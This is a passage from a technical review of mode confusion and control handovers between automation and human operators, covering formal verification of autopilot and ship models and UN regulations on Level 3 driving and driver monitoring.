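An imaginary ship can show all three faults. Its operator has two buttons, Take and Auto.

| Machine state | Group | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| A1: automatic, radar working | Machine steers | Radar fails → A2; limit reached → R; Take → O1 |
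| A2: automatic, radar failed | Machine steers | Limit reached → H; Take → O2 |
| R: waiting for the operator | Machine steers | Take → O1; time runs out → H |
| H: holding position | Ship holds position | Take → O2 |
| O1: manual, automation available | Operator steers | Auto → A1 |
| O2: manual, automation unavailable | Operator steers | The Auto button does nothing |

The ship can keep going while it waits for the operator if its radar is working, but otherwise it has to stop at once. After a radar failure or a stop, the automation stays off until engineers inspect the ship, which the model leaves out.

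The operator's screen shows "LIMIT REACHED" and "TIME EXPIRED" when those events happen, and nothing when the radar fails. The handbook describes only three states:

- In **Auto**, the machine steers. "LIMIT REACHED" leads to Request, and the Take button leads to Operator.
- In **Request**, the machine keeps steering until the operator presses Take.
- In **Operator**, the operator steers, and the Auto button leads back to Auto.

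Six machine states and three handbook states make 18 possible pairs. Starting from A1 and Auto, the search reaches six of them.

| Machine | Handbook | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Auto | No fault |
| A2 | Auto | No fault yet |
| O1 | Operator | No fault |
| H | Request | **Error state** |
| R | Request | **Blocking state** |
| O2 | Operator | **Augmenting state** |

The ship enters the error state if the radar fails unseen and the traffic then reaches the limit. The screen shows "LIMIT REACHED", so the operator believes the machine is still steering, but the ship has stopped.

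In the blocking state, the waiting time can run out. "TIME EXPIRED" appears on the screen, and the handbook does not explain it.

The augmenting state may be the most dangerous. The operator presses Auto and believes, based on the handbook, that the machine is now steering, but the button has done nothing and nobody is steering.

The designer can fix all this by adding a "RADAR FAILED" message and expanding the handbook. The handbook now explains that the ship will stop at the limit if the radar has failed, that "TIME EXPIRED" means the ship is holding position, and that the Auto button does not work after a radar failure or a stop. A second search again reaches six pairs, and none is faulty.

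The repair has doubled the number of states in the handbook, from three to six. Heymann and Degani want the user model to be correct and as small as possible, so they propose a procedure that merges machine states wherever the operator can do the task without telling them apart. On this ship, no two states can merge without creating a new fault, because each allows a different set of events. Shortening the handbook would therefore require a ship with fewer states. For example, if the owner fitted a second radar so that one failure made no difference, A2 would disappear from both models.

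### The MD-88 autopilot

The best-known application of this idea concerns a surprise during a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set the new altitude, which armed the autopilot's capture function to level the aircraft off there. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically entered a mode for levelling off smoothly and disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which cancelled the levelling-off mode. With capture disarmed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb at 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed that altitude. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

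The only sign of the danger was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from one window of the mode display.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, tested whether a computer could have found this problem. His model of the autopilot has two variables. One is the pitch mode, which can be climbing at a set rate, climbing at a set airspeed, levelling off, or holding altitude. The other records whether capture is armed. Six events can change these variables. Four are pilot actions, and the other two are the aircraft nearing the selected altitude and reaching it.

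The pilot's mental model has a single yes-or-no variable, which says whether the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. The capture button switches it on or off, and reaching the altitude switches it off. Levelling off is not part of this model, since a pilot might reasonably regard it as a detail of how capture works. The two models agree as long as this rule holds:

the pilot expects a capture ⟺ capture is armed, or the aircraft is levelling off

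Rushby gave both models to Murφ, a program that explores every reachable state. In about a quarter of a second it found a counterexample:

1. The pilot arms capture. The pilot expects a capture, and the autopilot will perform one.
2. The aircraft comes near the altitude. The autopilot starts levelling off and disarms capture. The rule still holds.
3. The pilot selects a climb rate. The autopilot is no longer levelling off and capture is not armed, but the pilot still expects it.

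This is what happened to the crew. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the same interaction by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed that capture should stay armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude and holds it. Rushby added their change to his model and searched again, but he had to make two more changes before the search found no more problems.

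| Version of the autopilot | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Original | Selecting a climb rate during levelling-off cancels the capture |
| Capture stays armed until the aircraft holds an altitude | Pressing altitude hold on the way up disarms capture, but the pilot still expects it |
| Altitude hold suspends capture without disarming it | Pressing the capture button during levelling-off should cancel the capture, but the aircraft levels off anyway |
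| The capture button does nothing during levelling-off | No fault in any of the 7 reachable states |

The second row is the strongest argument for using a computer. Leveson and Palmer's repair introduced a new surprise that they did not report. They did warn that the change might conflict with other goals of the design, and they thought it might need hysteresis to stop the autopilot from switching rapidly between modes.

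Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot and offered it only to explain the method. He chose the altitude-hold repair because it fitted both the pilot's mental model and Rushby's original model of the autopilot. He chose the last repair for simplicity, without asking whether pilots would like a button that sometimes does nothing. The analysis also started from a known surprise. The analysis shows that the search can rediscover a real problem and expose flaws in a proposed repair, but not that it would find unknown problems in a full-sized autopilot.

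### Flight guidance without a model of the pilot

Butler, Miller and colleagues studied the flight guidance system of a civil aircraft with a theorem prover, a program that helps an expert construct a proof step by step. They wrote the pilot's expectations as logical statements about the system and did not model the pilot separately. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl did not model the pilot either. Bolton and colleagues report that the three applied both a model checker and a theorem prover to a simplified flight guidance system and showed that they could find every kind of design feature that Leveson had linked to mode confusion.

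A model checker runs automatically but can handle only models of limited size. A theorem prover can handle larger models, but it needs an expert to guide it and is less likely to find problems the expert did not anticipate.

Analysts can use the same approach to check a display directly. Campos and Harrison examined a pump that delivers medicine into a vein. Three messages on the top line of its screen meant that medicine was flowing, so the check required one of them to appear when, and only when, the pump was delivering. The check failed because pressing a function key replaced the top line with a different message while medicine was still flowing. Byrnes and Sturton checked a car's specification in a similar way.

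These checks don't depend on what operators believe, and they work on larger systems than the two-model method does. But a failed check does not show that anyone would be confused. A nurse who has just pressed the function key probably remembers that the pump is running, while one who arrives a minute later does not know. Rushby objects that logical statements can describe the user only in a very simple way, whereas his own method can represent, for example, a pilot who cancels an earlier command.

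Writing the statements can also take a lot of work. Campos and Harrison needed nearly 3,000 statements to show that the user of another pump could get from any of its 54 screen states to any other, because each pair of states needed its own. Harrison, Martinie and colleagues compare three sets of tools, CIRCUS, PVSio-web and IVY, that could make such checks part of ordinary design work.

### Mode confusion as failed refinement

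Bredereke and Lankenau complained that nobody had defined mode confusion exactly, and borrowed a definition from the theory of specifications. A program refines its specification if it does nothing the specification forbids and never refuses anything the specification requires. They treat the operator's mental model as the specification and the machine as the program.

The theory describes behaviour by traces and failures. A trace is a sequence of events that can occur. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse once the trace has happened. A machine P refines a mental model M if:

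traces(P) ⊆ traces(M) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(M)

If either condition is false, the machine can surprise the operator. Bredereke and Lankenau call the surprise a mode confusion if it still occurs when both descriptions include only their safety-relevant parts.

The second condition is necessary because a machine can surprise people by doing nothing. The imaginary ship's dead Auto button adds no event to any trace, so comparing traces alone would miss it. Some real telephone systems have the same problem. Someone who puts a caller on hold and dials an emergency number may discover during the emergency that they cannot put the emergency operator on hold to pass information to the first caller.

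Refinement allows the machine's behaviour to be narrower than the operator's expectations, but not broader. If a pilot knows that a system responds within one to five seconds, and it always responds in two, the pilot is never surprised. The system passes as a refinement, but a check that required its model and the pilot's to be equivalent would reject it. Bredereke and Lankenau suspect that other researchers insisted on equivalence because their tools could not test for refinement. Refinement does seem to be enough to prevent surprise, but it doesn't ensure that the operator's expectations are useful, since an operator who believes that "anything might happen" is never surprised but cannot plan a handover.

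Their definition also shows why it is hard to find afterwards where the confusion began. In one of their examples, a machine has four modes and the user's model of it has three. The machine and the model diverge at the second input, but their outputs stay the same until the fourth, so an investigator who looked only at the moment of surprise would miss the divergence two steps earlier.

They applied the method to Rolland, a robotic wheelchair that steers around obstacles by itself. A user who did not notice the detour would probably keep the joystick where it was, and the chair would continue in the wrong direction. The designers therefore made the chair return to its original heading if the joystick had not moved. This changes the machine to fit the user's expectation, so it does not depend on anyone reading a display.

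### Whose mental model?

The methods that use a user model depend on a description of what operators believe, which is hard to obtain. The psychologist Donald Norman observed that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable, and hard to "run" in their heads. Operators learn and forget, and during a task they think only about the parts that seem relevant. Two pilots with the same training may believe different things. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) still describes extracting an accurate mental model from an operator as a challenge.

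Heymann and Degani can largely avoid this objection because their user model represents the information that operators receive. If the ship's handbook is wrong about the Auto button, that is a fault regardless of what any particular operator believes. Analysts can also read and check training material, which they can't do with a pilot's beliefs.

Rushby replies that he wants to find designs that invite error, and that he needs only a plausible belief to do this. He argues that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately." Bredereke and Lankenau, who quote him, add that a problem found with an imperfect model may well recur with other people.

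These replies are good when the search finds a fault but weaker when it finds none, because that result applies only to operators whose beliefs match the model. An operator who has forgotten a page of the handbook has a different model, which nobody has checked.

Analysts can partly close this gap by checking several models. Javaux starts with a model of everything an operator needs to know, then lets the rarely used parts fade, as they would in a person's memory. For an autopilot, the resulting model led to confusion under rare conditions. Crow and colleagues proposed building mental models from questionnaires and refining them until they reach the smallest one that is still safe. If even that model has dozens of states, the system may be too complicated for anyone to operate reliably.

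Rushby also tested a forgetful pilot. He added an event that can reverse the pilot's belief about capture at any moment, and the search immediately found many errors. He then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. The search then found no action whose result would surprise the pilot. The imaginary ship could use a similar light for "automation unavailable". The proof works without this light because an operator with a perfect memory could work out from earlier messages that the Auto button would not work, but an operator starting a new shift would need the light.

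### Adding the operator's tasks and mistakes

An operator can understand every mode and still do something dangerous. Bolton and colleagues therefore review a second group of methods, which model what people do to reach a goal. A task model breaks the goal into activities and single actions, with conditions for when each may start. The model checker then explores the task together with the machine and its surroundings.

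In one of their own examples, a driver with cruise control approaches a place where traffic merges, followed by a traffic light. The requirement is that the car never passes a red light. The search found a way to break it:

1. The driver reaches the desired speed and switches on cruise control.
2. A car merges, and the driver accelerates to stay ahead of it.
3. The light turns red, and the driver takes a foot off the accelerator to slow down.
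4. The car slows to the cruise speed, stays at that speed and passes the red light.

Lifting the foot had a different effect than in manual driving because cruise control was still on in the background. Each step is reasonable, and a real driver would probably notice and brake, but the search cannot measure how many would brake in time.

Task models of this kind assume that people follow the procedure. Bolton and Bass relaxed this assumption by having a program insert mistakes, such as leaving out an action, repeating it or doing a different one. They also modelled slips of attention. With these methods they found problems in a radiation therapy machine and in a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief.

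Analysts have to limit the number of operator mistakes they consider because the combinations multiply quickly. If a procedure has 20 steps and each can go wrong in three ways, there are 60 ways to make one mistake, 1,710 ways to make two, and 30,780 ways to make three. The result does not cover an operator who makes more mistakes than the limit.

Cognitive models also represent why people make mistakes. Curzon and colleagues modelled a cash machine user whose main goal is to get money and whose secondary goal is to get the card back. They found that this user might take the money and leave the card behind. They changed the design so that the user has to remove the card before the cash comes out, and proved that this fixed the problem.

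Handovers can borrow a design from cash machines that return the card before dispensing the money, so that people don't leave the card behind. An operator who presses Take may regard the job as done and forget a smaller step, such as telling the engine room. A designer could require that step before the transfer, though in an emergency it would delay the transfer. Cognitive models are harder to build than task models, and when Bolton and colleagues wrote their review, no study had compared how well the two scale to large systems.

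### When the models get too large

The MD-88 model had seven reachable states. Adding ten independent on-or-off variables, such as warning lights or switches, could raise that to as many as 7 × 2¹⁰ = 7,168 states, and adding 30 could raise it to about 7.5 billion. Researchers call this growth "state explosion". A user model increases the number further because each machine state may combine with several beliefs, and a second operator multiplies it again.

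Analysts limit the number of states by leaving out detail. Rushby's model omits altitude values and includes only the events of nearing and reaching the selected altitude. Including altitude in whole feet up to 40,000 would have multiplied the number of possible states by about 40,000. The simplified model also allows impossible sequences, such as an aircraft reaching an altitude before coming near it. This is safe when checking that something never happens, because a requirement that holds in a model that allows too much also holds in a stricter one. The impossible sequences can cause occasional false alarms, which the analyst can remove by adding detail.

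Quantities that change continuously, such as speed or wind, are harder to handle. According to a review by Bolton and colleagues, techniques available in 2012 could handle no more than about six of them. They also report that Rushby and others had used a model with continuous quantities to find a known problem with an older version of the Airbus A320's speed protection.

This simplification affects timing most. The ship's model contains the event "time runs out" but not how many minutes pass first, so the search cannot show whether the operator can respond in time. Analysts can add clocks, but then they can fully verify only simpler models. Bolton and colleagues also found almost no work on extracting timing, workload or situation awareness from such analyses. They suggest combining simulation of the large system with model checking of the part where a person and the automation interact.

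### Displayed but not noticed

Rushby's forgetful pilot is safe only if he or she looks at the light before every action. This is a strong assumption, because experienced 747 pilots often failed to check the mode display. Rushby acknowledges that his method does not cover excessive demands on an operator's attention.

Bredereke and Lankenau include the senses in their definition of mode confusion by comparing the operator's mental model with what the operator perceives of the machine. They list four causes: incorrect observation, wrong knowledge, a wrong idea of what matters for safety, and lapses in following a correct model. But someone still has to specify what the operator perceives. They also mention Hourizi and Johnson's criticism that people tend to notice what confirms the mode they already believe the machine is in. An operator who does this may miss the message that would correct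 the mistake.

A designer can at least find out which messages matter. On the repaired ship, the method can treat each message in turn as one the operator may miss.

| Message missed | Consequence |
|---|---|
| "RADAR FAILED" | At the limit, the ship stops while the operator believes the machine is steering |
| "LIMIT REACHED", radar working | "TIME EXPIRED" later appears when the operator did not know that any time was running |
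| "LIMIT REACHED", radar failed | The ship stops while the operator believes the machine is steering |
| "TIME EXPIRED" | The ship stops while the operator believes the machine is steering |

Every message on this ship is essential, so the proof fails if the operator misses any. If the screen showed the current state continuously, a missed message would mislead the operator only until they next looked at the screen properly.

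The search cannot show how likely an operator is to miss a displayed message. A model checker treats a flashing red panel and two small letters in a corner as equivalent if the designer has marked both as "shown". The Royal Majesty's receiver displayed "DR" for more than 34 hours, so a model that counted those letters as seen would have passed. Only a test with officers can show whether they would notice the letters, and the table above is a reasonable guide to which messages to test first.

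## The handover step by step

To hand over control, the ship has to display a message on the operator's screen and detect whether anyone has taken over. Rødseth and colleagues describe a ship in sheltered water whose automated controller has four states.

| State | Who steers | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | The operator | The operator transfers control to the ship |
| Automatic navigation | The ship | Traffic becomes too dense, and the ship issues a request to intervene |
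| Transfer control | The ship | The operator takes control, or the response deadline (T_DL) expires |
| Minimum risk condition | The ship, for example by holding its position | The operator takes control |

Without the transfer state, the ship might switch from automatic navigation straight to idle when traffic became too dense, and nobody would steer while the operator walked to the desk. The autopilot of Air France 447 similarly switched off without a transfer period when it lost its airspeed readings.

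These four descriptions leave some cases for the designer to settle. If traffic thins out while the ship is waiting, the ship could withdraw its request, but an operator who has just sat down might think the request still stands. An operator might also try to hand over the ship when traffic is already too dense. The controller should then stay idle and signal that it has rejected the handover. Otherwise, the operator may walk away and leave nobody steering the ship.

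### Acknowledgement

Two pilots who pass control between them have the same problem, and they solve it by talking. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, teaches an exchange in three steps:

1. The pilot who is flying says, "You have the flight controls."
2. The other pilot takes hold of them and answers, "I have the flight controls."
3. The first pilot repeats, "You have the flight controls," and looks to check that the other is flying.

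The first pilot keeps flying until the second pilot answers. The repetition confirms to the second pilot that the first heard the answer. The FAA recommends this routine because accidents have happened when an instructor and a student misunderstood who was flying.

Without the answer, a pilot might let go while the other was listening to the radio, leaving nobody flying. If a pilot takes the controls silently, both may end up flying at once. Something close to this happened on Air France 447. The two sidesticks of an Airbus A330 do not move together, and the computers add up their inputs unless one pilot presses a button to take priority. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot in the left seat announced that he was taking the controls and took priority. According to the French investigators, the pilot in the right seat took priority back almost at once without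 saying anything. A proper exchange would have settled who was flying, though it might not have saved the aircraft, since neither man had recognised the stall.

Pilots sitting side by side can repeat a sentence if the other misses it, but a ship and an operator on shore communicate over a radio link that may lose messages. Suppose they copy the pilots' routine. The ship requests a takeover, the operator accepts, and the ship confirms and stops steering. The operator starts steering when the confirmation arrives.

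| Message lost | What the ship does | What the operator does | Who steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Keeps steering | Nothing | The ship, until its deadline |
| Acceptance | Keeps steering | Waits for confirmation | The ship, until its deadline |
| Confirmation | Stops steering | Waits for confirmation | **Nobody** |

If the operator instead starts steering as soon as they accept, and the acceptance message is lost, both the operator and the automation will be steering. Adding a fourth message does not help, because the link may lose that one too. This is the two generals problem, and computer scientists have proved that no finite exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee that both sides switch together.

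A designer can avoid the problem by putting the switch in one place, on the ship. The ship accepts steering commands from only one source at a time, and it keeps steering itself until the operator's first command arrives. If any of the three messages is lost, the ship stays in control. The operator's screen has to show which source is in control, since an operator whose first command was lost may think they are steering. The ship also needs a limit on how long it can go without a message from the operator, in case the link fails after the transfer.

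The USS John S. McCain had only half of this arrangement. Only one console could steer the ship at a time, but in the backup mode control could pass to a sailor's console without the sailor accepting it.

### Level 3 cars under UN Regulation 157

Drivers can't be expected to answer a car in a set phrase, so its designers have to decide which movements count as an answer. UN Regulation 157, the first binding international rule for Level 3 cars, governs this decision. Governments adopted it in 2020 through the vehicle forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Later amendments raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

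The driver has to switch the system on deliberately, and it may start only if:

- the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over
- the system has checked itself and found no relevant fault
- the device that records who was driving works
- the surroundings and the road suit the system
- the road bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

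If one of these conditions is no longer met, the system normally has to immediately issue a request to intervene, which the regulation calls a transition demand.

The regulation sets different deadlines for planned and unplanned events. A planned event is one that the car can know about in advance, such as the exit the driver wants. The demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. The car has to wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before it begins to stop by itself, and it should then aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the minimum distance is therefore

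(36.1 × 10) + 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 361 + 163 = 524 metres

The warning and the stop together take about 19 seconds. At 60 km/h, 14 seconds and 201 metres are enough. For planned events, Regulation 157 therefore applies the stricter timing condition, T_DL > T_MR + T_F, and requires the car to give the driver at least 10 seconds.

An unplanned event, such as roadworks or a sudden downpour, comes with no such guarantee. The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects a closed lane 250 metres ahead would reach the barrier in seven seconds, before the driver's 10 seconds are over. The system must keep driving during the warning, and it may slow down. Here it would have to start braking within about 2.4 seconds to stop in time at 4 m/s², so the driver gets 10 seconds only if the car can deal with the obstacle alone.

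For a car at 130 km/h whose driver does nothing, the sequence is:

| Time after the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Starts the warning and switches off films or games on its own screens |
| By 4 s | Makes the warning more insistent |
| 10 s or later | Switches on the hazard lights and starts to brake |
| About 19 s or later | Stops |

If there is a severe fault, the car may begin stopping immediately. It normally stops in its own lane, though the later amendments let suitable cars change lanes first. The system then switches off, and the driver must restart the car before using the system again.

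This largely answers Inagaki and Sheridan's complaint for approved cars, and it goes further than SAE International's standard, which does not require a Level 3 system to be able to stop safely everywhere. However, a car stopped in a live motorway lane is still in danger, even with its hazard lights on.

### What counts as taking over

Under Regulation 157, a driver can take over in several ways. The driver can press the off switch, which must guard against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and which works only if the driver also has control of the steering. The driver can also turn the wheel with enough force for long enough, or brake or accelerate while holding the wheel. Once a transition demand has started, holding the wheel is enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive.

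Most accidental inputs therefore do not end automated driving. If a sleeping driver's foot slips onto the brake pedal and no hand is on the wheel, the system stays on. But a firm enough press triggers a transition demand, since it may be deliberate. The system may also weaken or block an input that would cause an imminent collision.

Steering is the weak point in this protection. The force needed to override the system has to depend partly on whether the driver is attentive, but a startled driver who jerks the wheel hard enough still gets control, and the car then cancels its own stop. Under this protocol, a driver who responds too early can be more dangerous than one who never responds, because the fallback only covers a driver who doesn't respond.

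### Drivers who stay responsible throughout

Level 2 cars come under a different regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which leaves the driver responsible for control the whole time. There is therefore no handover of the whole task and no guaranteed warning before the driver has to act.

Under Regulation 171 the car still has to check on the driver, but it checks whether the driver has disengaged from driving rather than, as under Regulation 157, whether the driver could resume it. It watches for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both, and warns a driver who seems inattentive. If the driver still does not react, the car brings itself to a stop.

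Regulation 171 also divides "on" into several modes. In active mode, the system is assisting. In stand-by mode, it is on but not assisting, either because it is waiting (passive) or because something prevents it from starting (inactive). A driver may therefore remember switching the system on when it is not steering, which can easily cause mode confusion unless the display makes the difference obvious.

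The wording of each requirement reflects what an authority can verify. Requirements that a system must always meet use "the system shall". Those whose success depends on circumstances use "shall aim to". For example, a system only has to "aim to" prevent foreseeable misuse by drivers. "Shall be designed to" marks requirements that are hard to test on the road, so an inspector examines the design instead.

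In January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed broader rules for these systems. The rules permit hands-off driving on motorways and let the car begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group. When the driver's hands are off the wheel, the car loses one of its two main signs that the driver is taking part and has to rely more on a camera that tracks the driver's eyes.

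### How a car checks that its driver is ready

TRL's *Technical study for General Safety Regulation, driver assistance monitoring systems DAMS* discusses a driver who is "available, ready, able and willing". A car can check availability fairly well. Under Regulation 157, it must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of a control, within the last 30 seconds. If the driver is unavailable by this test, the car gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

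A driver who falls asleep just after passing the check may therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the demand comes, and at least another 10 before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h the car covers about two kilometres in that time. A good eyelid sensor would detect sleep much sooner. The delay matters little as long as the road stays within the system's limits, but the driver would be asleep if something unplanned happened during those two kilometres.

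Readiness is harder to measure, because each sensor records only an outward sign of it.

| Sign | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Seat sensor and belt | Somebody is in the seat | Whether that person is awake |
| Posture | The driver can reach the wheel and pedals | Whether the driver knows that control is changing |
| Eyelids and head movement | The driver is probably awake | Whether the driver is following the traffic |
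| Gaze | The eyes point at the road or a mirror | Whether the driver has understood what is there |
| Hand on the wheel | Something is touching the wheel | Whether the driver is about to steer |
| Steering movement | The driver can turn the wheel | Whether the turn is deliberate and suits the situation |

Suppose a driver looks up from a film when the warning sounds. Within two seconds the driver is looking through the windscreen with a hand on the wheel, which satisfies every sensor check. But the driver hasn't looked in the mirror and doesn't know that a motorcycle is overtaking. This driver would pass under Regulation 157, which accepts a gaze directed mainly at the road ahead as proof of attention.

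Monitoring systems cannot currently detect directly that a driver's mind is elsewhere, according to the introduction to Regulation 171. In 2025, the Dutch research institute TNO was still investigating how a car might use a driver's gaze to judge how well they understand the situation (TNO, 2025).

Checking that the driver is looking at the road and has a hand on the wheel probably adds little to checking only one of these. Both are quick reflexes to an alarm, so a driver who does one without understanding the situation is likely to do the other too. How the driver steers in the first few seconds would be better evidence of understanding, provided the car can still take back control.

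### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

At a UNECE session on 22–26 June 2026, governments voted on Global Technical Regulation 26 (UNECE, 2026) and its companion, UN Regulation 185. Both new texts cover automated driving in general, including cars without a driver. Each text falls under a separate treaty. Countries in the 1958 treaty approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The 1998 treaty also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

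Regulation 185 is not yet in force. United Nations (2026), the official notice to the governments in the 1958 treaty, is dated 30 July 2026 and gives them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends in late January 2027. It will not bind a country that has objected or has announced that it will not yet apply the regulation.

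The global regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 treaty is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of the text. A country that cannot do so gives written notice of the reason.

Both texts classify automated features by whether they need a "fallback user", a person who has to take over when the system requests it. Features that need one are called ADSF-1, and those that do not are called ADSF-2. This roughly matches the distinction between Levels 3 and 4. An ADSF-2 vehicle may carry someone who is able to drive, but the fallback must not depend on them.

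When a vehicle leaves its operational design domain, an ADSF-1 feature can call its fallback user, but it must still be able to stop the vehicle. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a comment on the draft guidance, states that both types of feature must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with the traffic rules. "Aim to" allows for places where no such location exists, such as a long tunnel without a hard shoulder.

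*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the software company AUTOCRYPT, summarises the rule for ADSF-1 as a check that the user is ready before the transfer. If no fallback user is available, or the user does not respond, the vehicle has to enter a "mitigated risk condition", the new texts' term for a minimum risk condition. The user has to be "suitably engaged", which the adopted text ties to touching the steering wheel and looking towards the area relevant to driving. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rules, guidance proposed in April 2026 divides that area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. Depending on the feature and the situation, the driver may need to have looked at only one of these or at several.

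The same guidance work considers how a Level 3 car might ignore a police officer while its driver reads a newspaper. Under the British proposal, the system would have a strategy for detecting and following instructions from police and other road-safety agents, whether given by siren, lights or written sign. An ADSF-1 feature may do this by calling the fallback user. The duty to notice the officer would therefore fall on the system, as it should if the person is allowed to look away.

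### A safety case in place of fixed numbers

Regulation 157 includes times that an inspector can check with a stopwatch. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the new texts rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its "safety case" and the monitoring of vehicles after sale. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

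This suits the evidence on response times, since a single figure would be too short for some drivers and too long for others. But a company that allows eight seconds has to show that this is enough for its own customers, and an authority has to judge whether the company's tests prove it. The draft guidance would have companies test people who represent the expected users, not only engineers. For tests of the fallback response, however, the European Commission proposed removing the references to numbers of users and statistical methods from the explanation. Without those references, two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same test of 20 volunteers.

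The guidance is not final. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum is due to consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027. In a paper summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, Britain also found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessments have no matching requirement.

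Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted a set of amendments for a meeting on 6–9 October 2026. They concern the "deactivation procedure", the new texts' name for the handover, and nearly all of them fill gaps in it:

- An advance notice that the user should get ready would not count as the start of the procedure. The adopted text does not clearly define the start when the system initiates the handover.
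- The system would reduce its own control gradually as the user takes over, and could increase it again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely.
- The user would have to be physically able to reach the controls, might have to look at several areas, and would have to show an appropriate response to the transfer.
- If the available time ran out before the user was suitably engaged, the system would end the procedure and bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition. When the user had started the handover, it could instead resume automated driving.
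- The system would promptly inform the user that the handover had ended and why.

The gradual transfer would help when a driver grabs the wheel too soon, because the car could observe a few seconds of steering before giving up control. But while both are steering, neither has sole control, and drivers would probably complain about the wheel resisting them, as some did in George and colleagues' simulator. The system would also need to signal clearly when shared control ends.

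The promise to tell the user when a handover fails supplies the acknowledgement that the ship's four states lacked. Without it, a driver who has put a hand on the wheel but not looked up for long enough may think the takeover has succeeded.

China's own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect in July 2027. China's representative told a UNECE working party in January 2026 that the corresponding national rule builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that satisfies the global regulation may therefore still have to change its handover for China.

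### From automated to assisted driving

In December 2025, Germany and Britain proposed a more radical change to the protocol, which would let automated driving fall back to assisted driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the proposal among that year's documents. Under such a rule, a car that reached the end of its domain could keep steering as a Level 2 system while the driver supervised.

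Under Regulation 157, when a car's automated system switches off, the car must not automatically start another function that continuously steers or controls speed. The driver can switch on a Level 2 system, but has to do so deliberately. Emergency braking and similar protections stay on.

The governments appear to have postponed the question. In May 2026, the UNECE group that drafted the new texts put "ADS to ADAS transitions" (changes from automated to assisted driving) on its list of existing items to amend or improve after the June vote.

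The idea could help a driver who has just looked up, because the car would keep to its lane while the driver spent the first seconds finding out what is happening. For a driver who took over late, the car would still be moving and steering itself rather than stopping on a motorway.

But it invites the same mode error that BMW's owners could make with two separate systems, and here the car would change modes without the driver's order. A driver who mistook the chime for a routine check might touch the wheel and go back to reading, unaware that nobody was now supervising the car.

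A designer could reduce the risk by requiring the driver to accept assisted driving separately, with a different display and an immediate warning if the driver looks away from the road. If the driver did not accept, the car would stop as before. This would keep most of the benefit but add a step when the driver is already busy.

### Can a handover to an inattentive driver be safe?

Some engineers think no handover protocol can make Level 3 workable. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as a project at Google, abandoned a motorway system after testing it with employees around 2013. In 2017 its head, John Krafcik, described videos of them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles per hour. He thought they would struggle to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. The company decided to build only cars that never needed a person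 to take over.

Research on assisted driving supports this. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a study by Dunn and colleagues in which drivers who were used to these systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving by hand. It also cites a study by Reagan and colleagues in which drivers became more likely to disengage from driving the longer they had used the system.

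Both findings come from systems that required the driver's attention, and Waymo's testers had also promised to watch the road. The findings show that people stop supervising a machine that works well, but not that they are unable to respond to a loud alarm with 10 seconds' notice. Supporters of Level 3 can even argue from this evidence that, if drivers will look away regardless, a car that can drive without them for a while and then call them back is safer than one that needs their attention the whole time. The driver at Williston got no warning of the truck because his car had not detected a reason to warn him.

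Direct evidence on takeover times comes mainly from simulators. Drivers there take a few seconds on average, well within the 10 seconds that Regulation 157 allows, but the slowest take much longer. People who own cars with Level 3 systems could supply better evidence, but Mercedes and BMW have withdrawn theirs.

In 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission took a middle position. They concluded that a person in a self-driving car need not monitor the road but should be receptive to a transition demand. The demand has to be a clear signal to several senses and give the person enough time to regain awareness of the situation. The commissions disagreed with SAE International about events that occur without a demand. SAE expects a Level 3 user to notice a burst tyre and take over unprompted. The commissions thought this was unrealistic for someone who was legitimately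 not paying attention, so the car has to handle the problem itself or issue a transition demand.

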